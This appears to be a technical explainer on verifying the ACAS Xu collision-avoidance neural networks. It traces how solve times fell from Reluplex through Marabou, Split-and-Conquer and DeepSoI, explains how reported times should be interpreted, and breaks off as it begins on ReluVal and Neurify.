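# Solve times for verifying the ACAS Xu networks, from Reluplex to branch and bound on GPUs

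## What is being verified, and what does a solve time measure?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn, which way and how sharply. Its developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. The table's size raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks that approximate the table and fit in less than 3 megabytes.

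An approximation can go wrong at inputs that nobody has tried, and testing can't cover infinitely many inputs. A verifier is a program that either proves that a network satisfies a property throughout a region of inputs or finds an input in that region that violates it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier of the same name and tried it on the 45 networks, which researchers have used as their standard test ever since. Reluplex needed hours or days for many of the proofs, and later verifiers finish most of them in seconds.

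### The networks and the question

Seven quantities describe an encounter between two aircraft. The developers used five values for the previous advice and nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. They trained one network for each of the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations. Every network takes the other five quantities as inputs, namely the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The five outputs are scores for clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

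Write f for the network, X for a region of inputs and U for a set of unsafe outputs. The verification question is whether any x in X gives f(x) in U. If there is none, the property holds. If there is one, the property is violated and x is a counterexample. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put the same question the other way round: does every x in X lead to an output in a permitted set Y? U is then everything outside Y. For ACAS Xu, X is nearly always a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs. (Property 6 needs two boxes, one for intruders on each side.)

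Property 1 concerns an intruder at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the unmanned aircraft. The score for clear of conflict must then be at most 1,500. Property 3 concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the unmanned aircraft. In this case, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score. Property 1 covers a much larger box, because it leaves both angles unrestricted, while property 3 confines one to a range of 0.12 radians and the other to about 0.04. Box size affects running time because a larger box usually leaves more neurons whose behaviour varies across it.

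### Why 300 neurons are hard and five inputs help

A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs 0. If we knew the state of all 300 neurons, the network would reduce to a single linear function. We could then check whether that function can reach the unsafe set by solving a linear program (LP), which means optimising a linear function under linear constraints. Standard solvers handle LPs of this size quickly, but 300 neurons with two states each allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

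Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer. But these results concern the worst case over all possible networks. They don't imply that any particular one of the 45 is hard, and 2³⁰⁰ is a very pessimistic count for networks with so few inputs.

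Each of the 50 neurons in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a flat surface in the five-dimensional input space. Fifty such surfaces cut the space into at most C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,5) = 2,369,936 pieces, whereas 50 neurons that switched independently would have 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, about 10¹⁵. So nearly all of those combinations cannot occur for any input. With 50 or more inputs, all of them can occur.

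Having few inputs also makes it feasible to split the input region. Halving the range of all five inputs produces 2⁵ = 32 smaller boxes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the annual contest for verifiers, lists 3,072 inputs for the CIFAR-100 image classifiers and about 150,000 for VGGNet16, another image classifier. Halving the range of every input of a CIFAR-100 network would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. A few other benchmarks in the competition have as few inputs as ACAS Xu, but a method that is fast because it splits the input region need not be fast on images.

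### Bounds that are too wide, and two ways to split

Verifiers avoid going through all the combinations by using bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer, without solving an optimisation problem. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Under the rule given by Liu and colleagues, a verifier finds the lower limit of a weighted sum by multiplying each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit, then adding the products and the constant. For the upper limit, it swaps the two input limits. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

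The limits are always valid but often too wide. Consider f(x) = 2x − x for x between 0 and 1, written as a network in which one neuron computes ReLU(2x), another computes ReLU(x), and the output subtracts the second from the first. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] and [0, 1] for the two neurons, and therefore [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2] for the output. The true range is [0, 1], since 2x − x = x. The error arises entirely because interval arithmetic treats the neurons' values as independent, although both depend on the same x. An output of 2 would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x = 0 in the second. The bend in the ReLU doesn't contribute to the error, since both neurons are active throughout.

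Suppose the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The property holds, but the bound of 2 is too loose to prove it. If we cut the input range in half, the rule gives [−0.5, 1] on [0, 0.5] and [0, 1.5] on [0.5, 1], which completes the proof. This method, called input splitting, cuts the input region into smaller boxes and checks each one. With one input and n equal pieces, the combined bound is [−1/n, 1 + 1/n], so doubling the number of pieces halves the error. With five inputs, halving the width of the boxes in every direction produces 32 times as many boxes, so a good verifier chooses carefully which input to cut and where.

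ReLU splitting branches on neurons instead. A neuron is unstable if the computed bounds allow its ReLU to be either active or inactive somewhere in the region. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two, constraining the neuron's input to be at least 0 in one problem and at most 0 in the other. The neuron is then linear in each problem. But the new constraint usually cuts through the box at a slant, so the remaining region is not a box and simple interval arithmetic can't fully use the constraint. Reluplex and several later verifiers hand such regions to an LP solver, which takes far more computation per region than propagating bounds. But the search is sure to end, because no branch can split more than 300 times.

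### Complete and incomplete verifiers

An instance is one network paired with one property. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier would reach the right answer on every instance. An incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown". It usually replaces the ReLU function with linear limits that contain it, and stops if the resulting bounds don't decide whether the property holds. This replacement, called relaxation, is fast but adds error.

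Splitting alone doesn't make a verifier complete. For example, a network that computes 2x − x with two neurons never exceeds 1 on [0, 1], but interval arithmetic can't prove this by splitting the range. With n equal pieces, it gives an upper limit of 1 + 1/n, which is above 1 for every n. An LP proves the limit of 1 without splitting, because both neurons are stable and the network is therefore linear over the whole range. Completeness also depends on exact arithmetic. Reluplex uses floating point for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding error don't guarantee a correct result.

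The 2026 competition included a deliberately minimal program called SuperSimple, which does no splitting. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient and, if it finds none, tries to prove the property by bound propagation. In the table of Ladner and colleagues, it settles 92 of the 186 standard ACAS Xu instances, with 54 proofs and 38 counterexamples. About half of the benchmark is therefore easy by current standards, and differences between good verifiers must come mostly from the other half.

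A running time is therefore hard to interpret without the number of instances the verifier settled. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran their toolbox of the same name on property 3 in an approximate and an exact mode. The approximate mode took 52 seconds for all 45 networks but proved the property for only 29. The exact mode took 1,371 seconds and settled all 45. The 26-fold difference in time is not a fair comparison of speed, because the approximate mode left 16 networks undecided.

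### 171, 180 or 186 instances

Katz and colleagues defined ten properties but did not check every property on every network. Later work by some of the same people extended properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, which gives 180 instances. Properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each and bring the usual total to 186.

| Property | Requirement | Networks in Katz and colleagues | Networks in the set of 186 |
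|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the highest score | 36 | 45 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: advice is not clear of conflict | 42 | 45 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: advice is not clear of conflict | 42 | 45 |
| 5–10 | A specific requirement for one situation each | 1 each | 1 each |
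| Total | | 171 | 186 |

The 15 additional instances are not a random sample. For properties 3 and 4, Katz and colleagues had left out the three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away. In Tran and colleagues' per-network results, only these three networks violate property 3, and Reluplex found each counterexample within 3 seconds. Averages over 42 networks are therefore not quite comparable with averages over 45. The property holds in 139 of the 186 instances and is violated in 47, and three verifiers in the 2026 competition solved all of them.

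Some papers report these answers as SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which are easier to misread than "violated" and "holds". Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property, so SAT means that the property is violated and UNSAT means that it holds. The competition follows the same convention. Tran and colleagues define the terms the opposite way in their text, with SAT for safe networks and UNSAT for unsafe ones, but this is evidently a mistake, because their results table fits the Reluplex convention. For property 3, the table lists 3 networks as SAT and 42 as UNSAT, and the 42 include the 29 networks that the approximate mode proved safe. A reader who applies the definition in the text to the table will wrongly conclude that 42 of the 45 networks violate the property.

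### What a reported time can mean

A solve time can be either wall-clock time, which runs from the start of the program to its answer, or processor time, which adds up the time each core spends working. A verifier that keeps four cores busy for ten minutes uses ten minutes of wall-clock time and forty of processor time. Tran and colleagues used four cores for all their experiments. A wall-clock time measured on four cores doesn't show how long the same program would take on one core or on 64.

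Many papers also report one total for a property instead of a time for each instance, and a single network can dominate that total. Tran and colleagues report 111,880 seconds on property 3 for the divide-and-conquer mode of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. One network took 73,560 of those seconds, while the median network took 35. From the totals, they calculate that the exact mode of NNV is 81.6 times faster. Removing that one network from both totals reduces the factor to about 39. Both figures are correct, but 81.6 largely reflects the two programs' times on one difficult network, so users should not expect the same speedup on a different network.

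Solve time also depends on whether the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample. To prove that a property holds, it must cover the whole region, but it can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so the time depends heavily on luck and the order of the search. Reluplex found the violations of property 3 in seconds, while the proofs in the same set of runs took up to 6,156 seconds. I expect this pattern to be typical, but it isn't guaranteed.

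Katz and colleagues report that, on property 2, the only proof took 463 seconds and the 35 counterexamples took an average of about 2,350 seconds each.

Timeouts distort totals further, and authors treat them differently. Katz and colleagues report 394,517 seconds for the 41 networks on which Reluplex proved property 1 and list the four timeouts separately, without times, so the true total for all 45 is higher by an unknown amount. Tran and colleagues let slow runs continue, count how many passed one, two and ten hours, and include their full duration in the sum. Other authors could count each timeout as the time limit, which would make the total depend on the limit they chose. When the slower of two programs fails to finish, a speedup calculated from such totals is only a lower bound. If the authors leave out the unfinished instances for the slower program alone, that program can even appear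 faster than it is.

Startup overhead also matters when times are very short. This is the time a verifier spends loading libraries or preparing the graphics processor before it begins to solve. Ladner and colleagues measured between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds of overhead, depending on the program. That is negligible for a proof that takes an hour, but it can be most of the recorded time when the solving itself takes a second or two.

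## Why did Reluplex take hours or days, and what did Marabou change?

Reluplex looks for a counterexample by solving the linear constraints first and dealing with the ReLUs afterwards. Katz and colleagues expected that the program would never have to split on many of the 300 ReLUs, because they would not matter for a given property. This works well when a counterexample exists and is easy to reach. But a proof that no counterexample exists has to rule out every possibility, and for some ACAS Xu properties that took Reluplex more than a day. Marabou, its successor from 2019, kept the general plan, but its developers have since replaced most of the components.

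### Linear constraints first, ReLUs later

Reluplex uses two variables for each hidden neuron, b for its input and f for its output. Every b is a weighted sum of the f's in the previous layer plus a constant, which gives one linear equation per neuron. The relation f = max(0, b) is not linear, so the program keeps a separate list of the pairs that must satisfy it. In this form, an ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 600 hidden variables and 5 outputs, connected by 305 equations.

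Reluplex uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to satisfy the equations. Every variable has a current value, a lower limit and an upper limit. The equations form a table called the tableau, in which each row expresses one "basic" variable as a weighted sum of "non-basic" ones. In an update, the program changes a non-basic variable directly and recalculates the basic variables from their rows. If a basic variable lies outside its limits, the program must swap it with a non-basic variable from its row before changing its value. This swap, called a pivot, solves the row for the non-basic variable and substitutes the result into all the other rows. The non-basic variable must have room to move in the direction that brings the basic one back towards its limits. If no variable in the row has that room, the constraints contradict each other, and this branch of the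 search contains no counterexample.

Ordinary simplex stops once every variable is within its limits. Reluplex then checks its list of pairs. If f = max(0, b) holds for all of them, the current values describe a real run of the network and are a counterexample. Otherwise, Reluplex picks a broken pair and repairs it by setting either f to max(0, b) or b to f. The repair may push another variable outside its limits, so simplex has to run again, which can break the same pair again.

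These repairs could go on forever, so Reluplex counts the repairs of each pair and the pivots that prepare for them, and splits on the neuron when the count reaches five. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment. They prove that the search always ends under this rule if the simplex steps follow a known strategy for preventing endless loops.

### An example that needs no split

Katz and colleagues work through a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. Its equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 produces an output between 0.5 and 1. They describe the output as identical to the input, but the equations as printed give y = |x|, which equals x for these inputs.

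To start simplex, the program introduces one extra variable per equation: a₁ = b₁ − x, a₂ = b₂ + x and a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂. All three must equal 0. Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies every constraint except the lower limit of 0.5 on y.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
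| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, set a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f₁ differs from max(0, b₁) |
| Repair the pair by raising b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, set a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, set a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

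The search ends at x = 0.5 after three pivots and one repair, with the first neuron active and the second inactive. The program tried no other combination of active and inactive neurons.

### Tightening bounds, jumping back and rounding

Reluplex also derives new bounds on the variables during the search by applying interval arithmetic to the rows of the tableau. A row can express almost any variable in terms of others, so Reluplex can also work backwards from a condition on the output, whereas plain interval arithmetic only goes forward through the layers.

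A small change to the example shows the benefit. Let x lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and suppose the output y must again be at least 0.5. No such x exists, because y = |x| is at most 0.4. Going forward, f₁ and f₂ are each at most 0.4, so y is at most 0.8, which does not rule out 0.5. Going backwards, f₁ = y − f₂ is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The first neuron must therefore be active, so x is at least 0.1. Then b₂ is at most −0.1, f₂ is 0, and y = f₁ is at most 0.4, which contradicts the required 0.5. The proof needs no split, even though both neurons were unstable at the start.

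In a network with six hidden layers, each row combines many uncertain terms, so the first limits are much looser. Splitting on a ReLU tightens them, and Katz and colleagues often saw that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new limits fixed all the others as active or inactive. Because tightening takes time, Reluplex does it for one variable after each pivot and for the whole tableau only once every few thousand pivots.

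If a variable's lower limit ends up above its upper limit, the two contradict each other and Reluplex undoes one or more splits. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds that the contradiction follows from the fifth. The last three did not contribute to it, so Reluplex can drop them without exploring their other branches. This is back-jumping, a standard technique in programs that solve logical formulas.

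Verifying a large network can require millions of pivots, and exact fractions would make each one at least ten times slower, so Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic. After every 5,000 pivots, it measures the accumulated rounding error by putting the current values into the original equations. If the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the tableau from the original one. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

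### Eight easy queries and five general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with Gurobi and four SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers: CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat. SMT solvers decide whether logical formulas that contain arithmetic have a solution. Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear programs and for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The test had eight queries on two ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of four hours. Each query was whether a certain output could reach a certain constant, and the answer was always yes.

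Reluplex solved all eight in a total of 137 seconds, with the slowest taking 93. Gurobi solved three, each in one second, and timed out on the other five. Its logs show that it was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise. Among the SMT solvers, Yices solved two, in 1 and 37 seconds, MathSat solved two, in 2,040 and 9,780 seconds, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' failures to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs.

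Every query in the test had a solution, so the solvers never had to prove that none exists. The result for Gurobi also depends on how Katz and colleagues encoded the ReLUs. They gave each ReLU two switches, on and off, which add up to 1, and used a very large constant M. The output f then had to satisfy f ≤ M·on and f ≤ b + M·off. Gurobi first allows fractional switches during its search, and with both at 0.5 the two conditions let f rise to about M/2, which barely limits it. If b is known to lie between l and u, the solver can use f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l) instead. For b = 0, l = −1 and u = 1, this gives f ≤ 0.5. Gurobi would probably have done better with such limits, and Marabou's developers later used it that way.

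### Ten days for 166 answers

The main experiment covered properties 1 to 10 on the 171 instances of the original set. In the table below, each average is the total time divided by the number of networks, and the depth is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks.

| Property | Networks | Answer | Total time (s) | Average per network | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
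| 1 | 41 | Holds | 394,517 | 2 h 40 min | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| 1 | 4 | Timeout | | | | |
| 2 | 1 | Holds | 463 | 8 min | 88,388 | 55 |
| 2 | 35 | Violated | 82,419 | 39 min | 284,515 | 44 |
| 3 | 42 | Holds | 28,156 | 11 min | 52,080 | 22 |
| 4 | 42 | Holds | 12,475 | 5 min | 23,940 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 | Holds | 19,355 | 5 h 23 min | 58,914 | 46 |
| 6 | 1 | Holds | 180,288 | 50 h 5 min | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7 | 1 | Timeout | | | | |
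| 8 | 1 | Violated | 40,102 | 11 h 8 min | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9 | 1 | Holds | 99,634 | 27 h 41 min | 227,002 | 48 |
| 10 | 1 | Holds | 19,944 | 5 h 32 min | 88,520 | 49 |

Without the five timeouts, the solve times add up to 877,353 seconds, or about ten days. Property 1 accounts for 45% of that and property 6, a single instance, for another 21%. The average proof took hours or days for properties 1, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, but only minutes for properties 3 and 4.

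Much of the difference comes from the size of the input region. Properties 3 and 4 restrict all five inputs to narrow ranges, and property 4 fixes one of the angles at 0. Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. It leaves all five inputs unrestricted, so its region contains every distance up to 60,760 feet and the full range of both angles and both speeds. Katz and colleagues attribute its timeout to this large region and to the particular network.

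They also measured the effect of region size more directly. They took one network and five input points, and checked whether the advice stays the same when every input may move by up to δ. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01, 221 seconds with 0.025, 1,331 seconds with 0.05, 4,344 seconds with 0.075 and 14,560 seconds with 0.1. The network and the point were the same each time, and a box ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long. (The volume of a five-dimensional box grows by a factor of 100,000 in that case, so the time grew much more slowly than the volume.)

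### Where the time went

Reluplex's running time is the number of splits multiplied by the average time per split. Over the whole table, it made about 3 million splits, at an average of 0.29 seconds each. Most rows average between 0.2 and 0.55 seconds per split. The exception is the one proof of property 2, which took 463 seconds for 88,388 splits, or about 5 milliseconds each. The published results don't include an explanation for this difference.

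Property 1 needed about 37,000 splits per network, which is tiny compared with 2³⁰⁰. A full search tree of depth 47 would have over 10¹⁴ branches, so bound tightening and back-jumping cut off nearly all of them. But 37,000 is still a lot when every split leads to more simplex work. A pivot can change all 305 rows of the tableau, and the program may need many pivots to bring the variables back within their limits after a split or a repair.

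The limits also tighten too late. The original Reluplex derives them from individual equations and doesn't use the network's layered structure. As a result, it treats many neurons as unstable although no input in the region could switch them, and it can establish that they are stable only after further splits. Meanwhile, it spends time on repairs that may not bring it closer to a solution. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) points out that a repair can violate the linear constraints and that the next simplex run can violate the ReLU constraint again, in a cycle that only a split can end.

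Two further causes have more to do with the implementation. Reluplex examined the branches one at a time, although they are independent and several processors could share them. It also relied on GLPK, an external open-source LP solver. Reluplex's developers later reported that translating the problem for GLPK and reading the results back had limited its speed. Katz and colleagues didn't break down the running time, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

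### Marabou in 2019

Marabou began as a new implementation of the same procedure. It still looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, repairs broken ReLUs and splits on those that need repair too often. Its developers replaced GLPK with their own simplex engine, which removed the translation and gave them access to the engine's internal state. They also wanted more freedom in choosing values, because an ordinary simplex solver tends to push variables to their limits and the ReLU constraints may need values in between.

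The second change was symbolic bound tightening, a technique from another verifier, ReluVal. It bounds each hidden neuron's value using linear functions of the network's inputs, so the effects of two neurons that depend on the same input can partly cancel out. Marabou calculates these bounds during the search, using the latest information about which neurons are active.

The third was a divide-and-conquer mode that splits the input region. Marabou first tries to settle the whole region within a short time limit. If it fails, it cuts the region into smaller ones, puts them in a queue and gives each a longer limit. In the developers' tests, the first limit was 5 seconds, and each failure produced four new regions with a limit 1.5 times as long. Different processors can work on different regions. The mode can also help on a single processor, because smaller regions have tighter bounds, so solving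 all the parts may take less time than solving the whole.

The developers compared this mode with Reluplex on the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, with a one-hour limit, but they published the results as a plot without totals. Marabou used four cores in this test and Reluplex has no parallel mode, so the plot also doesn't show how much of any difference in speed came from the algorithm and how much from the extra cores. With four cores, Marabou was generally slower than ReluVal. The developers concluded that Marabou needed more reasoning about the network as a whole.

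Tran and colleagues published total times for Marabou, which they ran as a competitor to their own tool. Without divide and conquer, Marabou took 19,466 seconds on property 3 and 8,470 seconds on property 4, for 45 networks each. According to their speedup figures, that is only about 1.4 to 1.5 times faster than Reluplex in the same series of runs. With divide and conquer, the totals rose to 111,880 and 25,110 seconds. Three networks then took more than two hours each on property 3, and two did on property 4, while none took that long without it. The boxes of properties 3 and 4 are already small, so splitting them may have added more work than it saved. Divide and conquer should help more on properties 1 and 2, which Tran and colleagues didn't include.

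### Split-and-Conquer

*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) developed the divide-and-conquer mode into a general method called Split-and-Conquer. It first divides the problem into one part per processor. If a part exceeds its time limit, the method divides it into four, and the limit again grows by a factor of 1.5.

Every timeout wastes work, because the program abandons the attempt and starts again on smaller parts. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on this waste for properties that hold. Suppose the search starts by splitting the original problem into N parts, and each timeout produces N more. If there are t timeouts, counting the original problem as one, the attempts form a tree with Nt + 1 nodes. The share of timeouts, t/(Nt + 1), is then less than 1/N, and starting with more parts makes it smaller still. With N = 4, fewer than a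 quarter of the attempts time out. The wasted share of the time can be larger, because an attempt that times out uses its full time limit, while a successful one may finish early.

The method can divide either the input region or the states of a neuron. For neurons, Wu and colleagues look for a split that produces two parts of similar difficulty. Suppose one split gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives parts that take 150 and 160. Both add up to 310 seconds, but two processors finish the first pair after 300 seconds and the second after 160. To estimate the balance, they use a quantity called polarity. For a neuron whose input lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive, it is

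p = (a + b)/(b − a).

A neuron with limits −1 and 1 has polarity 0, and one with limits −1 and 9 has polarity 0.8. In the second case, the inactive branch leaves a much smaller range than the active one and is probably much easier to solve. The program therefore favors neurons with polarity near 0, chosen from the first 5% of the neurons still undecided, because early neurons affect more of the network.

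Polarity can also decide which branch to try first and which way to repair a broken pair. The branch with the wider range comes first, since it is more likely to contain a counterexample. Before the main search, another technique, iterative propagation, assumes one state for a neuron and tries for two seconds to show that this state is impossible. If it succeeds, the neuron must be in the other state, so the main search doesn't have to split on it.

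Wu and colleagues tested these variants on the same 180 instances, with a one-hour limit per instance. The times below include only the instances that each variant solved.

| Marabou variant | Cores | Violations found | Time (s) | Proofs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 40 | 17,224 | 101 | 57,398 |
| Input splitting | 8 | 45 | 4,884 | 130 | 48,954 |
| ReLU splitting | 8 | 45 | 5,009 | 125 | 45,036 |
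| Input splitting, polarity for branches and repairs | 8 | 45 | 5,480 | 131 | 51,413 |
| Input splitting, iterative propagation | 8 | 45 | 8,419 | 130 | 50,828 |
| Input splitting, both additions | 8 | 45 | 7,244 | 131 | 53,717 |

Input splitting raised the number of settled instances from 141 to 175. If we count every timeout as one hour, the total time fell from about 215,000 to 72,000 seconds, a factor of 3 with eight times as many cores. This factor is only a rough guide because of the timeouts. On ACAS Xu, polarity added only one proof, and iterative propagation added none and made the runs longer. Both were more useful on networks that process images.

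The proofs with input splitting were still slow, averaging 377 seconds. On the same cluster, also with eight cores, Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, proved 133 instances in 1,438 seconds, or about 11 seconds each, although it found only 39 of the violations. So Marabou's own simplex engine and parallel search had not removed the main disadvantage of the approach, at least for proofs on networks with few inputs.

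Reluplex was designed to avoid splits by repairing ReLUs, but by 2020 its developers had found that splitting almost immediately worked better on networks like ACAS Xu. For networks with at most ten inputs, Wu and colleagues reduced the number of repairs before a split from 20 to 1, a value they chose by testing different settings on a small part of the benchmarks. (They give 20 as the setting in the original Reluplex, while Katz and colleagues report 5.)

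### A replacement for the repairs

Reluplex repairs one broken ReLU at a time without measuring whether the assignment as a whole is improving. The next change, the sum-of-infeasibilities method of Wu and colleagues, added such a measure.

It begins with a relaxation of each unstable neuron. If b lies between l and u, then f must be at least 0, at least b, and at most u(b − l)/(u − l). These three lines form a triangle that contains the bent ReLU function. An LP solver can find a point that satisfies all the triangles, but the point may lie inside a triangle and not on the function itself. For each neuron, the error is

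E = min(f − b, f).

The first term is 0 if the neuron behaves correctly as active, and the second if it behaves correctly as inactive. In the two-neuron example, the broken pair with b₁ = 0 and f₁ = 0.5 has an error of 0.5. The errors sum to 0 exactly when every ReLU is correct, and the point is then a real counterexample.

An LP solver can't minimise this sum, because a minimum of two terms is not linear. But if we choose one of the two terms for each neuron, the sum becomes linear and the solver can minimise it. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose for n neurons, so the procedure, called DeepSoI, searches them at random. At each step it changes the choice for one neuron and solves the new LP. It keeps the change if the minimum is lower, or with probability exp(−10d) if the minimum is higher by d, so that the search is less likely to get stuck where no single change lowers the minimum. After two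 rejected changes, it stops searching and splits.

DeepSoI also uses the search to choose which neuron to split on. Whenever it changes a neuron's term, it records how much the minimum moves, and it keeps a running average for each neuron, weighting recent changes more heavily. It then splits on the neuron with the largest average, because fixing that neuron should bring the search closest to a counterexample or a contradiction.

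Wu and colleagues tested the method on 990 instances with eleven image networks, using one thread, a one-hour limit and Gurobi as the LP solver. The ordinary search with LPs and ReLU splitting solved 463. Adding DeepSoI raised this to 711, and also switching to the new rule for choosing splits raised it to 730. Gurobi on its own, using a mixed-integer version of the problem and precomputed bounds, solved 673, many more than the ordinary search. This supports the suspicion that the 2017 comparison had put Gurobi at a disadvantage.

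None of these networks is an ACAS Xu network, and there are reasons to doubt that the gain would carry over. On a small traffic-sign network with 600 ReLUs, the ordinary search settled all 90 instances in 2,435 seconds, while DeepSoI with the new rule took 15,238 seconds. The verifier ERAN also settled more instances than DeepSoI when the time limit was below 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepSoI spends longer on each branch and that easy instances may benefit from splitting sooner. Many ACAS Xu instances are easy.

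### Marabou 2.0 and what is left of Reluplex

At the 2021 competition, Marabou already ran without Reluplex, although Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) still describe Reluplex as its core in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. The program first tightened the bounds with DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation that uses linear limits instead of plain intervals. Some of the processors then ran Gurobi on a mixed-integer version of the problem, and the rest ran a new complete procedure that the developers had not yet published, probably DeepSoI, which appeared the following year. A good result for this entry would therefore be weak evidence about Reluplex's performance.

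*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the version in which DeepSoI officially became the default. At each new branch, Marabou 2.0 first runs DeepPoly with the latest bounds, then runs DeepSoI on whatever remains undecided. Its parallel mode splits the input region by default for networks with at most ten inputs, which include the ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi is now optional. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) list the same version of Marabou for both contests and state that it needs no commercial licence.

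The developers also made each split faster. Earlier versions added new equations to the tableau when they split on a ReLU, and then had to recompute it from scratch. Marabou 2.0 prepares an extra variable for each ReLU in advance, so a split only changes the bounds of existing variables. The developers found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. It also saves memory, because the program no longer stores a copy of the tableau for every split. Another improvement made the bound propagation before the search about 60 times faster.

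Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 instances, using one core, a one-hour limit and no external solver. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. In one search for a counterexample in a robot-navigation network, however, the time rose from 0.2 to 25.5 seconds. Some of the 745 instances use ACAS Xu networks, but with properties about patterns of active neurons rather than the standard properties 1 to 10. The developers' most recent times for the standard properties are therefore those from 2020.

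For ACAS Xu, the paper on Marabou 2.0 reports certificates instead of times. A certificate is a record of a proof that a separate program can check. This check is useful because Marabou, like Reluplex, uses floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce rounding errors. Each certificate contains the tree of splits and, for each final branch, a combination of the linear equations that contradicts the variables' bounds. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of the 180 instances, with 1.46 million final branches, or about 13,000 per proof. Its own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of these branches, and an established SMT solver confirmed the rest. Wu and colleagues describe the added running time as mild, but certificates don't yet work with the parallel mode.

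Marabou 2.0 still has the overall structure of Reluplex, with two variables for each ReLU, a simplex engine that tightens bounds as it works, and a search that splits on ReLUs only when it has to. But by default it no longer repairs broken pairs one by one between simplex steps, the procedure that gave Reluplex its name. According to Wu and colleagues, DeepSoI consistently outperforms that procedure in practice.

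## How did ReluVal and Neurify cut the times?

In the 2020 comparison on eight cores, Marabou with input splitting took an average of 377 seconds per ACAS Xu proof, and Neurify took 11. Neurify and its predecessor ReluVal both date from 2018 and come from the same group at Columbia University. ReluVal computes bounds on the outputs for a whole box of inputs, without a simplex engine, and splits the box in two if the bounds don't settle whether the property holds. It may go through hundreds of thousands of boxes, but each one needs only a few small matrix multiplications.

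### Expressions instead of numbers

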